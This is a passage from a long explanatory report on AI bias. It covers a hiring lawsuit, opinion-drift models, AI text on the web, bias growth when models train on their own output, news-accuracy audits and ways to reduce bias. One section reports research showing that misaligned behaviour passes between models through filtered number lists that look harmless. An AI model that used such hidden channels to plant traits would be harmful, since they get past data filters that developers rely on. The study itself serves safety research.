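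The court rejected the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose but let the case continue on the theory of disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group disproportionately. Passive bias could meet that standard. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court also refused to treat Workday as an employment agency, but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent" if they had handed it the task of rejecting and advancing candidates.

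In May 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that this preliminary step has a low legal bar. In June 2026 Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and a claim that its software uses signs of disability, such as employment gaps, to screen people out. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

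The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring their case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that its customers make the decisions, that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants who gave statements for the plaintiffs got the same results, rejection or no reply, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

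If that comparison is accurate, repeated rejections are weaker evidence that the tool is biased. The overall numbers also weaken that evidence. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance independently, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. If the chance were 3%, about one in 20 would be. Among millions of applicants, many would be rejected 100 times in a row without any discrimination.

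The plaintiffs also argue that the mention of Morehouse College on Mobley's CV could have revealed his race. Karvonen and Marks found that chatbots favoured Morehouse graduates, but they did not test Workday's software, which may work differently. A direct test would run Workday's features on matched CVs, at the settings employers used, and compare the results with what happened to real applicants. No court has yet ruled on whether the tools discriminated. On 9 March 2027, Lin will hear the request for a class action and Workday's motion.

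## Whether small shifts add up across a society

Reading default AI summaries of two historical events moved people's opinions by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. A shift that small could still matter if people pass it on to one another, if later models learn from text that carries it, or if millions of people receive the same answers and make the same mistakes.

### Passing a slant from person to person

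Tsirtsis and colleagues found that AI editing pushes social media posts in consistent directions, then built a mathematical model of what happens when people read one another's edited posts. It extends the Friedkin-Johnsen model of 1990, which is like the DeGroot model except that people always give some weight to their original opinions.

Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 (firmly against) and 1 (firmly in favour). In each round, people read the posts of those they follow and form a new opinion, which is a weighted average of their own original opinion and the opinions in the posts. The weight on the original opinion is their stubbornness, s. An AI system edits every post before anyone reads it. It preserves a share m of the writer's opinion and pulls the rest towards a fixed point, ν:

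*Opinion that readers see:* f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

*Person i's next opinion:* xᵢ(t+1) = s·xᵢ(0) + (1 − s)·Σ Wᵢⱼ·f(xⱼ(t))

Here Wᵢⱼ measures how much person j influences person i. If the AI edited everyone's original opinion just once, the average would move by (1 − m) times the distance between ν and the original average. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this the one-off bias. They prove that if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the average opinion eventually moves by:

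*Long-run shift:* one-off bias × (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40, the AI pulls towards 0.60, s is 0.3 and m is 0.8. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6, so the average settles at about 0.464.

The total shift levels off because each round adds only about half as much as the one before. In the first round, readers give the posts 70% of the weight, so their opinions move by 0.028. When they write their next posts, the AI preserves 80% of that movement and readers again give the posts 70% of the weight, so 56% of the movement carries over. The rounds therefore add 0.028, then 0.016, then 0.009, and the total approaches 0.064.

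The multiplier depends heavily on stubbornness. With m still at 0.8:

| Weight on one's original opinion (s) | Long-run shift as a multiple of the one-off bias |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 |

If people give their original opinions more than about 44% of the weight, the network shrinks the bias instead of amplifying it. Experiments with people support the underlying Friedkin-Johnsen model, but Tsirtsis and colleagues chose their values for this weight and did not measure them. The weight probably also varies by topic. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, eight weeks of covert arguments about basic income barely changed participants' opinions, which suggests that the weight can be high. However, those arguments came from a chatbot and not from people the participants followed.

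The team also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million connections. They estimated the AI's effect from edits made by Google's Gemma 3 and assumed that 60% of users put their posts through it. On abortion, average opinion always moved in the direction of Gemma's slant, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

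The figure of 8.9 is the highest from many combinations of assumptions, and it can mislead because it is a ratio. In the simulations, the AI edits every post by every adopter for 100 rounds, whereas real users write many posts without help. If the AI edited only a random tenth of posts in the earlier example, the long-run shift would fall from 0.064 to about 0.009 by the same formula. But the multiplier would rise from 1.6 to 2.2, because the one-off bias would fall proportionally more.

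Readers in the model also take every edited post at face value, and nothing outside the network, such as news or election campaigns, affects them. However, a more realistic model would not necessarily show a smaller effect. In one variant, Tsirtsis and colleagues let people use AI less as their opinions became stronger. Average opinion moved further in the AI's direction, even though the AI made fewer edits.

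### How much AI text later models could learn from

Marin-Llobet and colleagues fear that a slant could also grow through training data, if each model learns from the biased output of the one before it. They add that people, by contrast, have become less biased over the centuries.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or revised, based on 5.1 million pages from the Common Crawl archive. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Programs that detect AI text sometimes flag human writing as AI text, so the researchers used pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, to estimate how often this happens.

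A developer who favours well-known sources will collect a corpus with less AI text than the web as a whole, but cannot avoid it entirely. The share of AI text was 11.6% on the sites with the most important links, such as those of WordPress and the European Union, and 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of a German hair salon and a Louisville dog-walking service. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 that detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local papers.

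### Training a model on its own text

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether gender bias grows when a model learns from its own writing. They trained a very small version of Alibaba's Qwen on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which they used for the next round of training, and they repeated this for five rounds. After each round, the model had to choose a person's profession from two options, such as nurse and physician. The bias score measured how much the model's success depended on whether the biography described a man or a woman.

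The researchers tried four versions of the procedure by varying two things. They either kept training the same model from round to round or went back to the original model each time and trained it on the latest text. The model either completed biographies from their opening words or wrote whole ones after seeing three human examples.

| Version | Bias after human text | After round 1 | Highest | After round 5 |
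|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, completed biographies | 13.2 | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Original model each time, completed biographies | 13.2 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Original model each time, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

In three versions, the stereotype score ended 36% to 47% higher than it began. In the fourth, it rose and then returned almost to its starting point. By then the model's score on a general multiple-choice test had fallen from 42% to 25%, about the level of guessing, so it may have lost the stereotype along with much of what it had learned.

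There is stronger evidence that bias grows than that it compounds. When the researchers returned to the original model and had it complete biographies, 4.3 of the 4.7 points of growth came in the first round. The measures of bias also moved in different directions. In the version where the gap grew most, the model's preference for stereotypical sentences fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%, while a third measure doubled. Still, bias rose in all four versions in the first round while general ability hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only ability would have missed the increase.

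Real corpora differ from this experiment because they still contain a lot of new human writing. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier studies in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced "model collapse", where models trained repeatedly on model output lose quality and rare content. Researchers do not all use that term in the same way, and *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) compares several definitions. The earlier studies were about quality, but a simple calculation suggests why human text should limit bias too. Suppose a model exaggerates the average bias of its training text by a factor g, and that a share a of the text comes from the previous model:

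*Bias of the next model:* b(t+1) = g·[(1 − a)·h + a·b(t)]

Here h is the bias of the human text. Let g be 1.2. If each model after the first learned only from its predecessor, the fifth would have about 2.5 times the human level of bias, and the growth would continue. If 24% of each later model's training text came from the previous model, the bias would settle at 1.28 times the human level. The first model, which learned from people alone, would already be at 1.20, so the feedback would add little. With 75% AI text, the bias would settle at 3 times the human level, and above about 83% it would keep growing without limit.

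The calculation leaves out post-training, which can reverse a bias from one model to the next. This may have happened with the racial gap in Gao and colleagues' hiring test. Other slants have grown, including the difference Waight and colleagues found between models' Chinese and English answers about China's government. Successive models also differ in size and training methods, so neither trend shows how much of the change comes from training on AI-written text.

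### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer might try to stop the feedback by removing slanted passages from AI text before training on it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, found circumstances in which this would fail. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies made up of numbers and basic punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. The model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

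More harmful traits also passed between models. Training a model to write insecure computer code can make it behave badly on other subjects. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 this way, had it produce lists of numbers, and removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the filtered lists gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on lists from better-behaved models. The trait also passed to copies trained on correct solutions to school mathematics problems.

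Transfer required the two models to have the same or closely matched base models. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen did not reliably pass preferences to each other, although each could pass some to copies of itself. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could exchange them, probably because they share a starting point. This suggests that the numbers contained no coded reference to owls, since other models should have been able to learn from one too. Cloud and colleagues also prove that when two models start out identical and one changes slightly, a small training step on its output cannot move the other away from that change, and almost always moves it closer. They do not prove how much closer it moves.

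Hidden transfer is therefore mainly a concern when a company trains new models on the output of its earlier ones, as many do. A web page that ChatGPT wrote is unlikely to pass a hidden trait to another company's model, though that model could still pick up any visible slant in the page's wording.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile even between identical models. LoRA is a training method that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. In their tests on open models, preferences passed most strongly with an add-on of intermediate size, and the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, Qwen mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same instructions as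 in training, and in 12.9% when it had none. The rate before training was 8.9%.

Pretraining adjusts the whole model, so these results suggest that hidden transfer through a web corpus is unlikely. The question remains open for commercial models, because Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results with OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service works. Neither team tested a political slant.

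### People and AI systems learning from each other

The calculation about human text also assumed that people's own writing stays the same. If people take on a model's bias, the text they write without AI will carry it too.

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested two steps of such a loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but the first 50 people called 53% of them sad. An image-recognition program trained on these answers called 65% sad. A new group, who had called 50% sad on their own, then worked alongside the program. By the last of six rounds, they were calling 61% sad. They gave each answer before seeing the program's judgement of that set, so they had learned its bias rather than simply copying it.

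The bias did not grow when human answers replaced the program's, partly because those answers were less biased and partly because people are more willing to follow what they believe is AI. Participants who were told that the program was another person reached only 55%.

The program exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point lean towards "sad", it reproduced that lean. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it called every set sad. If nothing in the data distinguishes a sad set from a happy one, the program is right most often when it always gives the more common answer. Greedy decoding makes a language model repeat the majority view for much the same reason.

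No second program learned from the participants whose bias had grown, so the experiment does not show that the loop continues. The program exaggerated bias by a factor of five, but that figure may be specific to a small image classifier with noisy data. In the earlier calculation, a factor of five would make bias grow without limit once AI text passed 20% of the total. That would happen on the web only if language models exaggerated bias as much, and they often do not.

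Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, which drew White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, participants chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these effects last.

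The same learning can improve people's judgement. When people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, though the two had influenced them equally.

### Whether models and their users are becoming alike

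Different models are more alike on some subjects than on others. They edited posts in much the same directions and shared a preference for the status quo, but differed greatly in whether they would mock a head of state. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the models may edit similarly because they were trained on much of the same web text.

How often two models are wrong on the same questions is a better measure of shared error than how often they agree, because two accurate models will also agree. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong independently, both will be wrong on 1%, so checking one against the other will expose nine in ten of each model's errors. If both are wrong on 5%, it will expose only half. When two models make the same choice on a contested question, it is harder to tell whether they share an error, because there may be no correct answer.

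AI text also seems to have made the web more uniform. Dolezal and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI wrote or helped to write about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. Their sample covered English-language sites from August 2022 to May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform and weirdly cheerful*. Visokay and colleagues' figure is lower partly because it includes older pages. According to FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), Dolezal and colleagues found evidence that AI text makes the web less varied in meaning and more positive in tone, but no significant evidence that it makes the web less accurate or less varied in style. TokenFeed's *The internet is now 35% AI and suspiciously upbeat about it* reports that AI texts were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human texts were.

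The positive tone fits with Gemma 3's tendency to make posts more favourable to almost every topic. The similarity in meaning is harder to interpret because Visokay and colleagues found AI text most often on commercial and little-known sites, and pages advertising small businesses will resemble one another whoever writes them. Part of the 33% may therefore reflect what people use AI to write about.

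Burtch's study of programming contests found almost the opposite pattern. Entries became more alike in wording but not in approach. Contestants have a reason to look for a better approach than their rivals', whereas a hair salon owner may be happy with a page like everyone else's. AI may reduce variety mainly where people have little to gain from being original.

AI editing can also give many people the same polished style while making their opinions sound further apart. In the formula from Tsirtsis and colleagues, editing always brings opinions closer together. With m at 0.8 and ν at 0.60, for example, posts at 0.20 and 0.80 become 0.28 and 0.76. But several real edits they published made mild opinions stronger. A post in favour of feminism went from 0.70 to 0.97, and a post that counted as mildly against atheism went from 0.23 to 0.06. They chose these examples to illustrate the slant,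 so they may not be typical.

### What long-run data would decide

Researchers have observed the growth of AI text and changes in its tone and variety on the real web. Evidence that slants spread between people comes from simulations, and evidence that models and people take on each other's biases comes from short experiments. None of the studies here tracked a population's opinions over several years to see whether they shifted with the slant of the models people used.

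Social networks could supply some of the missing data. A platform that introduces an editing tool could offer it to randomly chosen communities first, then compare opinions there with opinions elsewhere. It would be most informative to study people who never use the tool but read posts by people who do, because the tool could affect their opinions only through the network. Researchers should test the tool beforehand to predict which way opinions on each topic will move. Gemma's edits favoured both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so if opinions of both rose in the communities with the tool, ordinary political events would be an unlikely explanation.

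A developer could measure feedback through training data by training two series of models that are identical except that one never receives text from earlier models. Running the same audit on each generation would show whether bias grows faster in the series that does receive it. Comparing models already on sale cannot isolate this effect, but it could show which biases are growing. Marin-Llobet and colleagues want companies to keep old models available for such comparisons.

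A population's average opinion can stay the same while its members become more alike, so loss of variety has to be measured separately. Researchers could randomly assign some communities to use a single assistant and others to use a mix, then track the spread of opinions and the range of solutions people propose to practical problems. If variety fell only in the communities with a single assistant, the cause would be the shared model rather than AI use in general.

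Such studies will become harder to run as fewer people remain unexposed to AI. Even people who never open a chatbot now read AI text on ordinary websites. Surveys and writing samples from before late 2022 will become more important for comparison, although they cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else that has changed since.

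## How AI compares with the sources it replaces

A slanted chatbot leaves its users worse informed only if they would otherwise have found something better. Someone who asks a chatbot why Seattle's workers went on strike might instead have searched the web, read a newspaper feature, seen a post on social media or asked a friend. These sources have slants too. The harm of relying on AI is the difference between its slant and that of the source it replaces, so an answer that misinforms one person can still be an improvement for another.

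Suppose half of a country reads a newspaper that leans six points left on some scale, and the other half reads one that leans six points right. Everyone then switches to a chatbot that leans two points left. Each person now has a less slanted source. But the newspapers' slants cancelled out across the country, so the average slant has moved from zero to two points left. People who hold the optimistic view emphasise the smaller slant of each person's source, and people who hold the entrenchment view emphasise the shift in the average.

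Most audits cannot measure either change because they test only chatbots. The strike experiment used Wikipedia as a comparison, and some hiring studies used human recruiters, with mixed results. Direct comparisons are rare for news.

### Propaganda and disguised partisan sites

*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, August 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. It reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results fared worse.

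That last finding matters because far more people read the summaries than ask a chatbot for news.

The comparison also depends on how we judge a page of search results. A careful reader may learn more from a page that lists a propaganda site next to a fact-check than from a chatbot's verdict, but the same page may mislead a careless reader. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that the greater threat from AI is what it absorbs and repeats, because state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media and tailor their stories to search engines. But those tactics also work on people who do their own searching.

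NewsGuard's regular audits sound more alarming. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims about the news, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. The rate in an earlier NewsGuard report (2025) was 35%, about double that of the year before. Both results are compatible with the NPR test, since the chatbots still avoided repeating the claims most of the time. The regular audits did not test ordinary search engines, so they cannot show whether people would have done better without AI.

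NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. In June 2026 it launched its own $6-a-month chatbot, which draws only on sites NewsGuard considers reliable (NewsGuard, 2026). The announcement quoted the 35% figure, although the January audit had produced a lower one. The NPR result is more credible because it favours NewsGuard's competitors.

In September NewsGuard published an audit of partisan websites made to look like local news. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), seven chatbots gave 168 answers to questions about elections, and 48.2% cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. For example, a voter could see The Alaska Navigator cited without learning that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind it.

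The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If the chatbots cited one side more because it had produced more text, their bias was passive, even though the sites' owners slanted the articles on purpose.

The audit's questions involved 12 sites that NewsGuard already knew to be partisan, so the result does not show that half of all election answers cite such sites. It also does not show that a search engine would have done better, since a search engine might have listed the same sites, whose names and appearance can mislead people who visit them directly. The result is also a reason to buy NewsGuard's browser extension, which displays its ratings next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite.

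### Errors in answers about the news

AI is probably a worse source for people who would otherwise have read a public broadcaster's own report. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, including the BBC, evaluated more than 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, as Çıtak (2026) reports.

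Sourcing was the most common problem. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, notes that 31% of answers had sourcing problems, such as attributing incorrect information to a news outlet. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other assistants were all below 25%. The assistants seemed to be improving. In a BBC study published in February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems of some kind, compared with 37% in the EBU's study.

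These figures describe how well AI conveys journalism, so they implicitly compare AI summaries with the original articles. A summary can hardly be more faithful to an article than the article itself. But a person who would never have opened the article may still be better off with an imperfect summary, and the study does not show how many users this applies to.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, and other organisations have since run their own tests. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. At least 54% therefore failed without a factual error. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* lists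 the other flaws that counted as failures, including a clear partisan lean or a citation of an outlet controlled by a foreign state.

The 90% figure is hard to interpret because it combines false statements with judgements about lean, which depend on the baseline. Newspaper articles might also do badly under the same rules. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a more useful result. The answers that looked most professional, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. If this is right, readers who judge answers by their polish will trust the ones most likely to contain such errors.

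The British fact-checking charity Full Fact got better results with settled questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored repeated answers to 22 of them, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main piece of misinformation associated with the more sensitive questions. Some of the errors were systematic. Several chatbots presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. England has most of the country's people and presumably most of its web pages, so material about England may have crowded out material about the other nations, though the rule was not necessarily England's every time.

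AI models seem to have more trouble with new falsehoods than with older ones. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. The models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact's fact-checkers had written about the claims, so publishing a correction evidently does not always change a model's answer.

How AI compares with other sources therefore depends on the question and on where else the user would have looked. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots now avoid some of earlier models' obvious mistakes but still give voters a less complete picture than state and local sources do. Asking a chatbot therefore leaves a voter less fully informed than visiting the election office's website would, but probably better informed than relying on a rumour. Williams's optimism rests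 on a comparison with social media, but none of these audits compared chatbots and social media on the same questions.

### Whether chatbots correct false beliefs

Chatbots can correct false beliefs when someone instructs them to. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to rebut that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT moved people's views towards the consensus among economists.

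In both experiments, researchers told the model which side to argue, but an ordinary user gets the model's default answer. The newsletter Anchor Change describes a poll of American voters who had used AI for political information or might do so. Of these, 43% said they would use it to check claims, second only to summarising news or political topics (44%). Whether this makes their beliefs more accurate depends on the default answer, which the audits suggest is usually right on well-documented questions and less reliable on new ones.

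A correct answer can also leave the wrong impression. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, writes that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. For example, an answer might explain a conspiracy theory at length and give the evidence against it in one sentence at the end.

A pull towards expert opinion is a slant if the baseline is the spread of public opinion, as the minimum wage example showed. If the baseline is accuracy, the pull does harm only when the experts are wrong. A chatbot would then spread their error to people who might otherwise have heard a dissenting view.

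### The range of claims

Even if AI answers were as accurate as the web, they might cover less of it. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this for 27 systems, from models of late 2022 to GPT-5. They gave every system 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and important figures from 12 countries. A program split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated the diversity of the claims on each topic with a measure that ecologists use for species:

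*Effective number of claims:* D = exp(−Σ pᵢ·ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i, so D depends on how many different claims there are and how often each appears. If four claims are equally common, D is 4. If one makes up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, D falls to about 2.6, because a reader will mostly see the same claim.

Diversity had grown over the three years in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen, with especially large gains in Google's Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This counts against the prediction that AI output keeps getting narrower. Still, no system matched the web pages that a Google search returned for the same topics. GPT-5, the best of them, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic and the search results 3,110:

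*Advantage of search over GPT-5:* 3,110 / 2,621 ≈ 1.187, or 18.7%

Wright and colleagues consider this a minimum, because they used at most the top 40 pages for each topic and their method of equalising the samples probably understates the diversity of search. The gap was much larger for the average model, which produced about 940 effective claims from memory. When it was also given passages from web pages, it produced about 1,600, roughly half as many as search. Larger models produced less diverse claims than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so return to the same material.

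However, the study compares what a whole population could encounter through each source. A person with a passing question about the Berlin Wall would not read 40 pages or send a chatbot 200 requests. The study does not show whether one chatbot answer contains fewer distinct claims than the one or two pages that person would open. More claims are also not always better, since a page of invented history adds as much to diversity as a page of good research. Wright and colleagues say that diversity should be considered together with accuracy and relevance.

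They also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English version significantly better for five countries, and there was no significant difference for the other three. All the requests were in English, so an English speaker using a search engine would probably have found much the same slant. The loss is greater for someone who would otherwise have read a local source in translation.

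### One answer with no visible author

Even if AI and older sources were equally slanted, readers could allow for a newspaper's politics more easily because it has a name and a reputation. Suppose a reader knows that a paper leans six points to the left and mentally subtracts five, leaving one. If the same reader subtracts nothing from a chatbot that leans two points, the chatbot has more influence despite being less slanted. Readers can also allow for the slant of an acquaintance, whose enthusiasms they usually know. But many people choose newspapers they agree with and see no slant to subtract, which reduces this advantage of older sources.

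Like a chatbot's answer, a list of search results has no single author, but readers can sometimes see from the list that the sources disagree. If a chatbot leaves a dispute out of its answer, readers can't tell from the answer that the dispute exists.

The number of providers matters because, as in the newspaper example, many sources with different slants can partly offset one another, which a few with similar slants cannot do. Competition might produce more variety. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) argues that no chatbot can seem neutral to everyone in a country whose left and right disagree about basic facts, and that companies seeking profit will probably build products for partisans. The AI market would then resemble the newspaper market, with opposing slants from products whose owners are at least known.

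A chatbot can also give different users different answers, whereas a printed newspaper gives every reader the same text. Kunkel and colleagues found that models' answers on the environment shifted with the ideology a user had stated. If a model tells conservatives and liberals what each would like to hear, its average slant may be close to zero while both groups become more certain of what they already thought. Social media feeds already differ from person to person, so this is a drawback mainly compared with newspapers, broadcasters and encyclopedias. This variation also makes chatbots harder to criticize, because a critic may not know what other users were told.

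### Asking for another view

Chatbot users who get a one-sided answer can ask for the other side, which newspaper readers cannot do. If an answer about a strike favors the strikers, a user can take a few seconds to ask for the best case against them, and the chatbot will usually write one. For someone who does this regularly, a chatbot could be a better guide to a dispute than any single newspaper.

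No one seems to have published a count of how often people ask for other views, but indirect evidence suggests it is uncommon. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Following a link takes less effort than thinking of a counterargument to request, although a person might well request counterarguments without following links.

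Users also have to think of asking for another view. Most people know that abortion has two sides, but fewer would suspect that an AI's advice about wind turbines depends on whether a policy is already in force. Even if they ask, the second answer comes from the same model. If its training data contains little writing by a minority, its version of that minority's argument may be thin or may come mostly from opponents. Wright and colleagues made 200 requests per topic to each model, and the web pages still contained a wider range of claims.

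## What can reveal or reduce the bias

Users can ask for the other side when they suspect a slant, but it is mostly up to developers, auditors and lawmakers to deal with slants that users don't suspect. They can step in at any stage, from collecting the text to labelling the answer. Changing the training data gives the most stable results, according to Trhlik and colleagues, but it is expensive because the developer has to retrain the model. Later fixes cost less but often leave some of the bias in place.

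### Changing the training data and publishing what is in it

Trhlik and colleagues reduced gender bias in small models by adding gender-reversed sentences to the training corpus, which made it 59% larger. They put the corpus of Meta's Llama 3 at about 15 trillion tokens, so the same method would add almost 9 trillion more if gendered words were equally common there. The retrained model also learned some features of language more slowly, though it nearly caught up with longer training.

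Reversal works for gender because "he" can be swapped for "she". An article that sympathises with strikers has no obvious counterpart, so someone would have to write an opposing article, or give existing opposing articles more weight and decide how much. Filtering needs no new text, but filters often remove harmless writing about minorities.

With any method, the developer also has to check the model's general ability, because a method that simply made the model worse could seem to make it fairer. Trhlik and colleagues compared 16 standard language models and found that the more capable ones tended to be more biased (a correlation of 0.75). They recommend trying methods on small models first, because training one takes about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a Google model from 2018. Their small model responded to a range of methods much as BERT did, but BERT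 is itself tiny by current standards.

It is hard for outsiders to propose changes to a training corpus without knowing what it contains. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* lists what a summary discloses: the amount of data within broad bands, the date when collection ended, and yes-or-no answers about types of source.

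Compliance has been poor. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticized OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing new models without a meaningful summary. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found 39 summaries when enforcement began and estimated that about 20 models lacked one. Most summaries earned a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The lab's larger collection, *GPAI Training Transparency*, covers 80 summaries and notes that the EU's AI Office is reportedly investigating compliance.

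Even a complete summary would reveal little about slant. The duty is mainly meant to help people exercise their rights over copyright and personal data, and a "yes" next to "web pages" does not show what those pages contain. A list of the largest sources would not have exposed most of the state-media wording that Waight and colleagues traced either, because that wording had spread to ordinary websites.

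### Raters, written principles and internal representations

Developers can recruit raters from more varied backgrounds, but a majority vote would still discard the minority's preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe alternatives. Gordon and colleagues introduced "jury learning", which keeps dissenting judgements instead of reducing them to one label. Davani and colleagues found that models which kept individual raters' perspectives could do better than majority voting on subjective tasks. Developers still have to decide how much each group's dissent should count.

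Adding raters also helps less than one might expect if they tend to err together:

*Effective number of raters:* n / (1 + (n − 1)·c)

Here n is the number of raters and c is the correlation between any two raters' errors. With 1,000 raters and a correlation of only 0.05, the data are about as informative as data from 20 independent raters.

Training on written principles depends less on raters' tastes. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits the company has used in training since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. During training, the model receives a higher reward for answers that fit the traits better. Anthropic also puts instructions about even-handedness in the system prompt, the text that Claude receives before a conversation, and reports that this can make a substantial difference.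 Anthropic gives no comparison between models trained with and without the traits, so the effect of the traits alone is unknown.

Principles can have side effects too. According to another of the traits, it isn't Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. A model that took this trait very seriously might be worse at correcting false beliefs, even though Anthropic also asks for factual accuracy. Correcting false beliefs is one of the main benefits that optimists expect from chatbots.

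Researchers can also edit a trained model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it turns a text. A method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP) first trains a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether a text is about a man or a woman. It then removes the direction that the classifier relied on:

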